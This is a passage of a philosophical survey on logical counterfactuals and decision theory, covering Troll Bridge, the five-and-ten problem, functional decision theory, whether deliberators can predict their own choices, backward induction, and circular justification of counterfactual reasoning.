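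One reader thought the reasoning was sane. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing is a good idea, and that would require proving that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent logic can prove this about itself, so the bridge would blow up. Demski agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously wrong, but compared it with choosing a move in chess. A player has to work out where a move leads before he can call it insane. If he starts from "I would have to be insane to play that, so I would play the rest of the game badly", he may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, even though it looks insane only because he avoids it.

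Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because agents without the chicken rule are open to spurious proofs like the one about the $10, and agents with it are open to the proof about the bridge. We may need a completely different way to reject spurious proofs, such as a full account of logical counterfactuals, or we may have to accept that Troll Bridge is too hard. The rule still looks better than nothing, since the bridge proof requires a more unusual situation, involving a troll, than the choice between two banknotes that produces the $10 proof.

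### Finding out by trying

The agent with the banknotes could correct its mistake if it ever took the $10. So we could make it choose at random now and then, at moments it can't predict. If it faces the same choice often enough, it will learn that taking the $10 bill gets it $10.

Demski and Garrabrant object that an action can have different results as a rare accident than as a habit. Suppose you are applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read your character very accurately. If you steal only at random and very rarely, she may not foresee it, or may not think it worth punishing. You could then learn from your experiments that stealing is profitable. But if you became someone who steals whenever it is profitable, she wouldn't hire you.

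Random choice doesn't solve Troll Bridge either. A troll that objects to dumb reasons will presumably object to crossing at random. If so, an agent that respects proofs can again prove that crossing is bad. Demski considers an agent that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds more proofs. It may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 points each time, until it finds the proof, after which it never chooses to cross again.

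Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, propose learning from trials in a more systematic way. Their agent faces a long series of choices, and makes an estimate of its reward each time. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a certain reward. They call an agent rational if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it gets.
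- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent can go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose such an agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day and has always taken the $5 and expected $5. One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10, which is more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test it. Every test pays the predicted $10, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. After that it must expect at least $10 every day. Since it can't keep expecting more than it gets, it has to take the $10 on nearly every day in the long run. A spurious proof could at most supply a rival hypothesis, and the agent would still have to try the $10.

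Oesterheld and colleagues show that a computer can meet both conditions by holding an auction among the hypotheses before each choice. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays what it promised and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money and can't win, but every hypothesis gets a small allowance, so it can eventually bid again.

One approach doesn't define what an untaken option would have paid. A choice between two options shows why. The first always pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. Consider an agent that makes no random choices, knows every logical truth and always takes the better option. If it knows that it will choose the first, it also knows that the second is worth 1, so it chooses the second. If it knows that it will choose the second, it also knows that the second is worth 0, so it chooses the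 first. No such agent can exist. An agent that learns from trials gets 0 every time it takes the second option, so it learns to take the first.

The same result applies to mathematical facts that the agent has no time to compute. Suppose one option pays the value of a distant binary digit of π (0 or 1) and another pays 0.6 for certain. Standard theory implies only that the agent should work out the digit. If such digits are unpredictable for an agent with limited time, an agent that meets the two conditions will come to value the first option at about 1/2 and choose the second. It doesn't need a view about what would follow if the digit were different.

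This method also handles the security guard case better. If stealing paid well in rare tests but badly as a habit, a guard who stole regularly would soon earn less than he expected, and the first condition doesn't allow that to continue. The agent can also cross Demski's bridge if the troll punishes only an inconsistent logic, since every test yields 10. If the troll also blows up the bridge during tests, the agent will learn to stay away. Demski says of a similar learner that there is nothing wrong with avoiding something that hurts you every time you try it.

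However, these guarantees hold only in the limit of an endless series of choices. They don't determine what an agent should do the first time it faces a choice, or how many tests it will need. The theory also generally gives the same answer as evidential decision theory when someone predicts the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the agent learns to take only the opaque box, which a causal theorist would call a mistake.

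### Supposing that the program had a different output

When a choice will never be repeated, we need to work out in advance what an untaken action would lead to. Soares and Fallenstein argue that intervening on the action alone isn't enough. Suppose two identical, deterministic programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A causal theorist changes one program's action and leaves the other's alone. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1, so the theorist recommends defecting. But the two programs can't give different outputs, so some of the outcomes in this calculation are logically impossible.

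Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, handles this by changing what the agent supposes. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the agent asks what would happen if the theory recommended a certain action to anyone in its situation, rather than what would happen if it took that action. If the theory recommended cooperating, both programs would cooperate and get 2 each, instead of the 1 each would get if both defected. In the five-and-ten problem, if the theory recommended taking the $10, the agent would get $10. The agent makes these suppositions even when it can prove that the theory recommends something else.

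Schwarz's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to work out what follows from such a supposition, which they acknowledge is an open problem. He thinks it may not have a solution, for three reasons:

- When mathematicians suppose something impossible in a proof, they accept whatever they can derive from it. If the agent did the same, it could derive anything. It would follow both that the opaque box would be empty if the theory recommended taking both boxes and that it would contain a million dollars.
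- If the agent stays certain of basic arithmetic, it is certain of facts that together rule out its supposition. Its beliefs then no longer follow the rules of probability.
- The agent has to know how much else to change. Suppose the theory in fact recommends one action here and another in a different problem. If we change the first recommendation, we need to know whether the second stays the same.

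Berto and colleagues would say that the first problem can be solved, because what we hold fixed in a mathematical proof needn't be what we hold fixed elsewhere. But this doesn't solve the third problem. We can't use the theory's recommendations to decide what to hold fixed, because we need to know what to hold fixed before we can work out its recommendations.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on proof search and another based on graphical models. An agent that searches for proofs has to avoid spurious ones. With a graph, someone has to decide which parts of the world depend on the program's output, just as Pearl has to decide which way the arrows point. This is easy for two copies of one program, but harder for a rough prediction or for a program that usually but not always gives the same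 output.

Schwarz also thinks the theory recommends the wrong actions. In one of his examples, a man is certain that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So the theory recommends having children, although nothing he does now can affect whether he was born. Someone who accepts the theory may not object, and Schwarz grants that neither side can prove its judgements about such cases from neutral premises. But the example shows that supposing a different general rule can change even whether the agent would have been born.

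He wonders why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes the $10. This could have been true, since such agents could exist, even if they would not be following functional decision theory.

### A different program

Taylor developed a similar idea in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*. A robot reads its source code, A, and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that the output is X. It remembers having felt able to take Y, and asks what would have happened if it had taken Y. If we keep its code the same, we have to imagine A producing an output it doesn't produce. Taylor says this is a mistake, because if the robot had taken Y, its code would have been some other program, B, and the robot would have read B when it looked.

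On this view, the agent's beliefs about its own code depend on its policy, which specifies what it does in response to each possible observation. A proof that A takes the $5 no longer prevents the agent from considering taking the $10, because an agent that took the $10 would have code other than A. The spurious proof therefore does no harm, and Taylor says the chicken rule isn't needed. Supposing that it takes the $10 also involves no logical contradiction, so the agent can draw any number of conclusions from that supposition.

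This approach also requires the past to differ. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Leong likewise changes an agent's earlier nature when he considers what a person who takes both boxes would get by taking only one.

In the comments, Demski objected that the nearest world in which the agent has different code may be very different from ours. Suppose an agent has faced the same choice many times, and going left has always earned it a reward of 10. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a program that goes right despite that experience. Perhaps such programs mostly exist in worlds where going right yields 100. The agent would then go right, although doing so yields 5 in its own world. This is the cosmic-ray problem again, except that here the strange circumstances make the untaken action look too good.

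Taylor answered that logical counterfactuals are stranger. They require us to imagine that a calculation meant to find the best action correctly returns "go right", when the best action is obviously to go left. It is easier to imagine that the agent has some other goal or isn't trying to maximise anything. Demski found her idea more plausible after this exchange but still expected it to fail in his example. Taylor agreed that the imagined worlds could be strange in ways that cause problems, and acknowledged that she had no complete theory. She also thought Troll Bridge might still be a problem, depending on how we choose the alternative code. For example, if we just add a special instruction to cross the bridge, the troll could reasonably call that a dumb reason for crossing.

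Her claim to have a better starting point than functional decision theory is fair, because she doesn't have to reason from contradictions. But many programs take the $10, and she still needs a way to say which one the agent would have been running.

### No fact about the other action

Taylor's other alternative, which she had previously accepted, is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, only the series of actions it takes and observations it makes. Before it acts, the agent doesn't know which action it will take, so it can use the material conditional to work out what follows if it takes the $5 and what follows if it takes the $10, then choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Once it knows what it did, every conditional about the other action is vacuously true, so the comparison is no longer meaningful.

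This removes the need for impossible suppositions, but it makes the value of an action depend on what the evaluator knows. Taylor points out that one agent will find it hard to judge another's choice. An onlooker who has already worked out that a program will take the $5 can't say that it would have done better with the $10, although the program itself may still be comparing the two.

Demski thinks that someone who denies counterfactual facts should use conditional probabilities instead of material conditionals. To avoid dividing by zero, he would treat the probability of a result given an action as basic, not as a ratio of two other probabilities, a view Hájek has defended. An agent could then be certain that it will take the $5 and still believe that it would probably get $10 given that it took the $10. Demski claims that such an agent could pass both the five-and-ten problem and Troll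 Bridge. But it could do so only if its conditional probabilities were sensible, and the rules of probability don't require them to be. An agent that is certain it will take the $5 could just as consistently believe that it would get nothing given that it took the $10.

If we keep Taylor's material conditionals, the agent can compare its options only while it doesn't know what it will do. If it becomes certain too early that it will take the $5, it can infer that taking the $10 would be a disaster, and its certainty becomes self-fulfilling. Taylor accepts that someone who holds this view probably needs the chicken rule, and that Troll Bridge is then a problem.

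## Can someone who is choosing treat the choice as settled?

Taylor's agent can compare its options only while it doesn't know which one it will take. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that a person deciding whether to do something can't even say how likely she is to do it. If they are right, a choice looks different to the person making it than to anyone watching, and the alternatives may exist only for her.

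Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions of the claim. On the weak thesis, someone who is choosing doesn't give any of her options a probability of zero or one. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, she gives them no probabilities at all. Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. The waiter can think it 70 per cent likely that she will order red, and she could have thought so herself that afternoon. But on the strong thesis, she assigns no such probability while she is making up her mind. Levi (2007) explains in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that she can predict only that she will take one of her options.

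### A bet on one's own action

The best-known argument for the strong thesis is about betting. Nina has to do either A or B. She likes them equally and gives each a probability of one half. Someone offers her a bet that costs 6 and returns 10 if she does A. Going by her probability, the bet returns 5 on average, so she should expect to lose 1. But obviously she should buy it, because she can then do A and gain 4, and she gives up nothing by doing A.

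Nina should also buy it at 9.99. If we measure her probability for A by the highest price she would pay per unit of payout, it is 1, not one half. The same reasoning gives B a probability of 1. She can't do both, so these probabilities contradict each other, and a defender of the strong thesis concludes that she has no probability for either.

This version is Rabinowicz's extension of an argument by Levi, in which A is strictly better than B. The offer of a bet gives Nina four options, since she can combine either action with buying or refusing. At any price below the full return, her best option is to buy the bet and do A. So if her probability is her betting rate, she is certain that she will do A. By the weak thesis, B is then no longer an option for her. Every option she has left is a rational one, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out. Levi avoids this result by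 denying that she has the probability. (He doesn't accept the extension to equally good options. Nobody would pay 10 for each of the two bets, he says, and the only price that her preferences settle is the price of a bet that she will do one or the other.)

Spohn's version uses betting odds. Suppose Nina prefers B to A by 3. A bet that costs 6 and returns 10 if she does A would gain her 4, which makes A worth doing. A bet that costs 3 and returns 5 has the same odds but would gain her only 2, so she should refuse it and do B. Her decision depends on the size of the gain, so no particular odds express how likely she thinks she is to do A.

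Rabinowicz objects that although Nina wants the bet together with the action, she may not want the bet by itself. A driver stuck behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Similarly, if Nina has any doubt that she will do A after buying the bet, she may not want to pay 9.99 for it. Levi answers that, by hypothesis, she can simply choose to do A once she has the bet. If she can't, she isn't deciding whether to do A, and he has no objection to her predicting whether she will.

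That is a fair answer, but it doesn't address a simpler objection, that offering the bet changes what it was supposed to measure. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example that doesn't involve a choice. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, because he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars by falling asleep, he would still be awake at 5 a.m. He can be reluctant to rely on that bet and still have some idea of how likely he is to sleep on an ordinary night.

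Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, describe the general problem as a difference between believing A and believing that A would be the case if one bet on it. Nina gives "I will do A" a probability of one half, and "if I bet on A, I would do A" a probability close to 1. The price she will pay for the bet reflects the counterfactual, so we can learn little from it about how likely she thinks "I will do A" is.

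Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that could measure the prediction. Nina agrees to either buy or sell the bet on A at a fixed price, with no idea which the other party will require. This commitment gives her no new reason to do A or to avoid it, as long as she acts before she finds out. Suppose she judges such offers by their worst expected result. At a price of 6, she expects to lose 1 if she has to buy, and at 4, she expects to lose 1 if she has to sell. She expects to lose nothing either way only at 5, and dividing 5 by the bet's payout of 10 gives her original probability of one half. Rabinowicz admits that people rarely have so little idea which side they will have to take, but the example shows that a probability for one's own action need not be incoherent.

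The betting argument therefore works only if a probability is just a betting rate. James Joyce similarly replies that probabilities for one's own actions are hard to measure but not incoherent. Hájek adds a case where Nina seems obliged to have them. She likes A and B equally, so she could let a coin decide. If she knows that the coin is fair, she should give each action a probability of one half.

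### Is there anything for the probability to do?

Spohn also argued that probabilities for one's own actions have no use. Nina chooses the action she likes best, however likely it is, so we have no reason to attribute such probabilities to her.

Joyce accepts part of this. As Liu and Price (2019) report in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, he thinks that "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always bad reasoning, but that we need these probabilities to explain how a person controls what she does. In his model, a belief about what one will decide is self-fulfilling. As A comes to look better, Nina grows more confident that she will decide on it, and once she is certain, she has decided. This isn't wishful thinking, because her belief produces the evidence that supports it.

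Rabinowicz suggests other uses for the probabilities that people assign to their own choices. A person who thinks she is unlikely to take an option can save time by not thinking hard about it. These probabilities also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known puzzle, a man believes that Death has predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo and is waiting for him there. The more he leans towards Aleppo, the more likely it is that Death is there, and the better Damascus looks. When he leans towards Damascus, the reverse happens. To describe his changes of mind, we need to say how likely he thinks he is, at each point, to choose each city.

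Hájek also objects to how the diner's opinion is supposed to come and go. This afternoon she thought it 70 per cent likely that she would order red. When she opens the wine list, she is supposed to lose that opinion without having learned anything, and to have one again once she has decided. Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. Miss Marple was 75 per cent confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 per cent confident, and there is no other figure to report until she has finished thinking.

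This answers the complaint about gaps, but it would allow someone who thought fast enough to have no gap. Liu and Price think there is also a deeper reason for the gap. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks, "Will you have toast, and do you expect to order toast today?" The guest can say what he expects only by deciding whether to have toast. If she had asked what he expected to order tomorrow, he could have answered from his habits. Liu and Price take their explanation from the philosopher Richard Moran's discussion of the "transparency" of a person's own thinking. If someone asks whether I believe that it is raining, I think about the weather, not about my state of mind. Similarly, someone who asks herself what she is going to do now thinks about what there is most reason to do.

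The guest's phone could predict his order from a record of his breakfasts. Liu and Price answer that the phone is not part of the agent in the relevant sense, because it shares no responsibility for the decision. They accept that the thesis fails if we use "agent" or "credence" more loosely. In their view, Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce uses "self-fulfilling belief" for what others would call an intention, and he agrees that a person who is deciding may ignore her evidence about what she is likely to do.

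Hájek can still reply that a person may have an opinion without attending to it. The guest might have a definite expectation about toast that he isn't consulting. Even if transparency shows which question he is answering, he may still have an answer to the other one. The thesis is more defensible as a claim about how he should reason. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction*, describes it as the view that it isn't rational to consider evidence about what one is likely to do when deciding whether to do it. Even this may be too strict. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) argues against a complete ban, but holds that what an ideally rational and strong-willed person would do still matters to the rest of us.

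### What an onlooker can evaluate

If Levi is right, an onlooker has a probability for A while Nina doesn't. But like the student and the neuroscientist, they can still agree about what would happen if she did A. The strong thesis excludes only unconditional probabilities for her options. She can still have a probability for each result given each action, and Levi thinks she should use these to evaluate her options. The onlooker can use the same probabilities. In Hájek's holiday example, he believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq instead of Italy. On the strong thesis, while he is choosing, he can't say how likely she is to worry, because that would fix how likely he is to go to Iraq. But he and his travel agent can agree that she would worry if he went to Iraq.

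On Levi's view, which options are available does depend on the deliberator. If Nina becomes certain that she won't do B, then B is no longer available to her, even if she still has the power to do it. Hájek thinks this isn't what "available" means. Someone who is certain that she will order the red wine is still able to order the white, and anyone at the table can see that she is. On his view, the alternatives don't depend on her standpoint at all.

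The dispute has a larger effect on Newcomb's problem. Levi takes the story to mean that, given either prediction, the agent will probably choose as predicted. To work out how likely each prediction is given each choice, we also need a probability for the prediction itself. Suppose the predictor is 60 per cent likely to have foreseen one box, and the agent is 95 per cent likely to choose as predicted either way. The probability that she takes one box is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. An onlooker can accept that figure, but on Levi's view the agent can't, so he denies that this is a proper decision problem. His objection doesn't apply if the story instead gives the probability of each prediction given each choice, as in the usual evidential calculation, because the agent then needs no probability for her own choice.

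An onlooker can't always announce a correct prediction, because the person being predicted may hear it and do the opposite. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) compares puzzles of this kind with the halting problem, which no program can solve. But the onlooker can work out what each action would lead to without knowing which one the person will take.

### A game that should end at once

When two people choose in turn, each has to consider what the other would do after a move that may never happen. Adam and Beth play the following game, where the numbers in brackets are Adam's payoff followed by Beth's.

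| Who moves | If they stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | (1, 0) | Beth moves |
| Beth | (0, 2) | Adam moves again |
| Adam | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |

The standard way to solve such a game is backward induction, which starts at the end:

1. At his last move, Adam gets 3 by stopping and 2 by continuing, so he would stop.
2. Beth can work this out. If she continued, she would get 1, and she gets 2 by stopping, so she would stop.
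3. Adam can work that out too. If he continued at the start, he would get 0, and he gets 1 by stopping. So he stops at once.

They end up with 1 and 0, though both would have done better if they had reached the last move.

Now suppose that Adam continues, and Beth is surprised to find that it is her turn. She gets 2 if she stops. If *p* is the probability that Adam would continue again at the last move, continuing is worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to her. This is more than 2 if *p* is greater than one third, so Beth should continue if she thinks the probability is that high.

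She may well think so, because she has just seen him do something he had no reason to do if he expected her to stop. She has to revise her beliefs, and can do so in several ways. If she thinks his hand slipped, she will still expect him to stop at the end, so she should stop now. If she thinks he is the sort of person who always continues, she should continue. If she thinks he is rational and was hoping she would continue, she will expect him to take the 3 at the end, so she should stop.

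Adam's calculation depends on which explanation Beth would choose. If *q* is the probability that she would continue, continuing at the start and stopping at the end is worth 3*q* to him, which is more than 1 if *q* is greater than one third. So even a rational Adam might continue if he thought Beth would probably think he was irrational. But she would stop if she realized he was reasoning this way.

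### Can a theory of play undermine itself?

Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Game theorists often assume common knowledge that the players are rational. Rabinowicz points out that this already conflicts with the weak thesis, because if Adam knows that he is rational and has worked out what a rational player would do, he knows what he will do. Rabinowicz favours the weaker assumption that each player believes the others are rational but needn't have any view about himself. In a game with several moves, Adam does need a view about his own later moves, but Levi allows him to predict those.

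In *Self-Refuting Theories of Strategic Interaction* (1989), Cristina Bicchieri found a different problem. Backward induction needs only limited knowledge. Beth has to know that Adam would be rational at his last move, and Adam has to know that Beth is rational and knows this about him. If Beth also knows all of this about Adam, as she would under common knowledge, she can work out that he stops at once. If she then gets a turn, something she thought she knew was false. But backward induction used her knowledge of Adam's rationality to predict what she would do on that turn. Bicchieri concluded that a theory of play can undermine itself if the players know too much of it.

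The theory implies that Beth never gets a turn, so nothing that happens will contradict it. But Adam stops because of what he believes Beth would do if he continued. The theory has to support that belief, and it can't do so by relying on knowledge that she would no longer have. Like the agent that never takes the $10, Adam never makes the move that would test his belief, so the belief is also hard to correct.

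In 1995, Robert Aumann proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction result. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) explains that the theorem covers a natural class of games and uses a model in which each player knows their own strategy but may be unable to tell some possible situations apart. A strategy specifies a choice at each of a player's moves, including those the game never reaches. Aumann requires each choice to be rational given what the player actually knows. Beth knows that Adam's strategy is to stop at the end, so her strategy must be to stop. Adam knows this, so he stops at once.

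Stalnaker argued in 1998 that common knowledge of rationality doesn't have this consequence. Beth's choice on her turn would depend on what she believed then, which may not be what she believes now. She can know that Adam is rational and, without being irrational herself, be disposed to give up that belief if he continues.

In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (2001), Joseph Halpern showed that Aumann and Stalnaker can both be right because they interpret a counterfactual differently. Both consider players who would choose rationally at any of their moves if the game reached it. To evaluate whether this is true of Beth, Aumann uses her beliefs in the actual situation, while Stalnaker uses her beliefs in the closest situation in which it is her turn. Stalnaker's approach gives Aumann's result if we add that reaching her move would not make Beth consider any new possibilities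 about how the rest of the game would go.

In the game above, Adam stops at once on both interpretations. Suppose that their rationality is common knowledge and he continues anyway. Beth's turn then really comes, so the closest situation in which it comes is the actual one. She still knows that he is rational, so she stops, and Adam, who knows that she will, has thrown away 1. The interpretations differ only about what Beth would have done if he had continued. In other games they allow different outcomes:

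| Who moves | If they stop | If they continue |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | (2, 2) | Beth moves |
| Beth | (1, 1) | Adam moves again |
| Adam | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

By backward induction, both players always continue and get 3 each. But suppose Beth would take a first move of "continue" as a sign that Adam was behaving foolishly, and would then think it more than two-thirds likely that he would choose (0, 0) at the end. She would then stop and take the 1. If Adam knows this, he should stop at the start and take the 2. So on Stalnaker's interpretation, the players can have common knowledge of their rationality and still fail to get 3 each, while on Aumann's they can't.

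Stalnaker's interpretation seems better for predicting Beth. Adam supposes that he continues, but Beth would see him continue and respond to what she saw. Aumann's result still holds if she would think he continued by accident, but that is a further assumption about her. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (2013) includes a similar assumption in a definition, under which each player believes that even if he changed his strategy, the others would still be rational and would still have the same sort of belief about everyone else.

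Someone watching the game can work through this without taking part. To say whether Beth would have continued, the spectator has to know how she would have explained Adam's move. The answer therefore depends on Beth's reasoning, not on the spectator's or Adam's. Adam could ask her about it before they play, but in the game that should end at once, she gets nothing if he stops, so she has a motive to say that she would continue.

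## Can a circular defence tell good counterfactual reasoning from bad?

Adam may never find out whether Beth would have continued, but he knows what would prove him wrong about her. It is less clear what could prove that someone's whole method of working out what would happen is wrong. If Leong is right that we can judge such a method only by using counterfactuals, then perhaps every method passes when it is used to judge itself.

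### Two farmers

Ida and Omar own neighbouring fields, and each of them plants either millet or rice every spring. The harvest depends on the summer:

| | Dry summer | Mild summer | Wet summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millet | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Rice | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Ida thinks summers can only be dry or mild, and Omar thinks they can only be mild or wet. Each considers their two possibilities equally likely. Ida therefore expects 5 from millet and 2.5 from rice, and plants millet. Omar expects 2.5 from millet and 7 from rice, and plants rice.

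Now suppose they ask which list a farmer ought to plan with. Ida imagines farmers using her list and others using Omar's, and works out how each group would do. But she can imagine them only in dry and mild summers, so she concludes that farmers with her list would average 5 and farmers with his would average 2.5. Omar concludes that farmers with his list would average 7 and farmers with hers 2.5. Their arithmetic is correct, and repeating it will not change their answers.

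A wet summer breaks the tie. Ida's millet yields 1, which she thought couldn't happen. She has discovered, without needing to imagine anything, that her list was too short, and she has to add wet summers to it. If she now considers all three kinds of summer equally likely, she expects about 3.7 from millet and 4.7 from rice, and she changes crops.

She would have learned nothing from a mild summer, because both of them allowed for it. She also can't use her own harvests to correct a mistake about a crop she never plants. She might believe that rice would rot in her field and see Omar's rice doing well next door, but to learn from it she has to assume that rice would do equally well in her soil.

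A method can also fail by its own standard. Petra, another farmer, plants whatever her almanac recommends. She then reads in it that farmers who follow almanacs harvest less than farmers who copy their neighbours. If this is true, she should stop following the almanac, and if it is false, the almanac is wrong about farming. Either way she should lose confidence in it, but she can't conclude that copying her neighbours is better, since her only evidence for that comes from the almanac.

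### Loops that can fail

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of circular argument. A premise-circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. A rule-circular argument instead uses the rule it defends to reach its conclusion. Ida's argument is rule-circular when she defends her list by working out how farmers would do in the summers on it.

The standard example is the rule that the future will resemble the past. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says he expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen, and he trusts this way of predicting because it has usually worked. But this reason for trusting it assumes that what has worked will go on working. Yudkowsky accepts the circularity because he can only examine his mind by using it.

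He doesn't accept every circular defence. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams. Nothing on the sheet contradicts this, but we can't explain how the right weight would have got there, and someone could just as easily write 30 grams on another sheet. By contrast, we can explain how brains that learn from experience came to be roughly right about the world, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning.

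Critics of circular arguments object that there are countless such arguments to choose from. Yudkowsky himself provides a difficult case, in which he imagines beings who think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing. When we ask why they still rely on this rule, they answer that it has never worked before, which by their rule is a strong reason to expect it to work next time.

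A wet summer would not persuade a farmer who reasoned like this. If rain had ruined his millet year after year, he would be even more confident that the next summer would be dry. So results broke the tie between Ida and Omar only because they learn from results in the same way. Even sensible people can draw opposite lessons from the same evidence. Suppose we draw nine balls from an urn, three red and six white. Someone who thinks each ball had the same unknown chance of being red, and that every value of this chance was equally likely, gives the next ball a 4/11 probability of being red. Someone who thinks the urn started with ten balls of each colour says 7/11, because seven of the remaining eleven are red.

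*All knowledge is circularly justified* replies that a circular justification looks attractive if the alternative is no justification at all. This gives us a reason to accept some circle, but no way to choose which one. Yudkowsky has no formal test either, and thinks we can tell good circles from bad ones by common sense.

He does describe how people find mistakes from inside a system of beliefs. People who lose their religious faith notice, while they still believe, that nobody answers their prayers, or that the story of creation makes little sense even on their own assumptions. They don't first clear their minds of religion and then examine it neutrally. They can find these problems because they have many beliefs, some of which conflict. The sheet of paper, by contrast, contains only two sentences, and neither could count against the other.

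Counterfactual reasoning is much more like a religion than like the sheet of paper in this respect. People have opinions about matches, physics, whose forecasts came true and which decisions were foolish, and they can use some of these opinions to criticise others. An agent that relied on Leong's set W and had no other beliefs would always approve of W, but one that also trusted its own observations could see something happen that W excluded.

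### The reply that won the prize

The farmer who expects the opposite of what he has seen may never change his mind, but he may well go hungry. Leong's prize winner, who writes as tailcalled, uses this kind of selection to escape the circularity. *Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"* argues that causation is real, but that we make up counterfactuals by altering our picture of a causal system.

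The laws of physics work almost equally well in both directions of time, so they don't show that the past produces the future. tailcalled appeals to entropy to show that it does. Suppose the universe had started from its last state and developed backwards. Nearly all disordered last states lead back to a disordered beginning, so something would have had to select one of the rare states that lead back to the orderly beginning our universe had. It is easier to believe that the orderly state came first. One reader answered that we would then have to explain the orderly state.

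The next part of the argument concerns a programmer who is about to switch on an AI. She treats the future of the world as depending on the code she installs. She compares two programs that behave identically, except that the first follows causal decision theory in some decisions where the second doesn't.

1. In each of those decisions, the first program takes the action with the best expected effects.
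2. The programs influence the world only through what they do.
3. So she should expect better results from installing the first program.

The same argument applies to any other decision in which a program departs from causal decision theory. The best program therefore behaves as if it followed that theory everywhere. The argument relies on three assumptions:

- The program affects the world only through its outputs. If other people can read the code and respond to it, the programmer may face something like Newcomb's problem, and causal decision theory can do worse.
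- The program has unlimited time to calculate. No real program could follow causal decision theory exactly.
- The programmer cares only about the consequences of installing the program.

tailcalled admits that none of these is realistic, but expects that relaxing the first would lead to a variant of causal decision theory that copes better with such leaks.

One reader objected that deciding whether one decision theory outperforms another already requires a decision theory. The programmer does judge programs by their effects, and concludes that the programs should judge actions the same way. If she asked instead which program she would be most pleased to learn she had installed, she might get a different answer. tailcalled claims only that if you think you can influence the world by choosing a successor, you should also want that successor to reason causally. This extends counterfactual reasoning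 from the choice of a successor to the successor's own choices, but it doesn't justify using that reasoning to choose the successor.

Evolution is supposed to fill that gap, because it needs no programmer. Organisms with slightly different DNA live in the actual world, and some leave more offspring than others, so nobody has to imagine how a variant would do. Similarly, if the farmers with the biggest harvests bought up their neighbours' land, most of the land would eventually belong to people with good lists, even if none of them had ever compared lists.

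tailcalled says that this turns a recommendation into a description. The claim that agents do better by reasoning causally contains a comparison with what would otherwise happen. We can instead say that agents who reason causally leave more copies and so become more common. This is true even if causal reasoning is only a side effect of whatever makes them successful. But tailcalled finds it more enlightening to say that they spread because they reason causally, and concedes that Leong's circularity may come back a bit at this point. To say that the reasoning made the difference is to say that they would have left fewer copies without it.

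The description alone explains why people reason causally, but not why they should trust that reasoning. To justify trusting it, we have to assume that selection favoured accuracy and that the questions we now ask resemble the ones our ancestors faced. This is plausible for questions about what would happen if someone struck a match or jumped off a cliff, but less plausible for questions about boxes filled by a nearly infallible predictor, which our ancestors never faced.

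### Does selection favour causal reasoners?

Which programs spread depends on which opponents they play. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, if every program plays against a copy of itself, cooperators get 2 and defectors get 1. So the cooperators spread, although defecting is the rational choice under causal decision theory. If programs play against others whose moves are independent of theirs, a program always gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the defectors spread.

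*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) makes causal, evidential and functional decision theory compete directly in a simulated environment. Topper thinks we could argue about which theory makes the most metaphysical sense, but should use whichever best maximises expected utility. This is a sensible way to choose a program for a known environment. But whoever writes a simulation has to decide how often copies meet and whether players can recognise each other. To know which theory is best in general, we have to decide which environments count and how much, which again means comparing lists.

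### A theory that recommends another

In July 2022, Leong published *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*. He had been stuck because he didn't know how to reason well inside a circle, and any advice on how to do so would also come from within some framework. Stephen Casper's *Dissolving Confusion around Functional Decision Theory* had now given him an example to work with.

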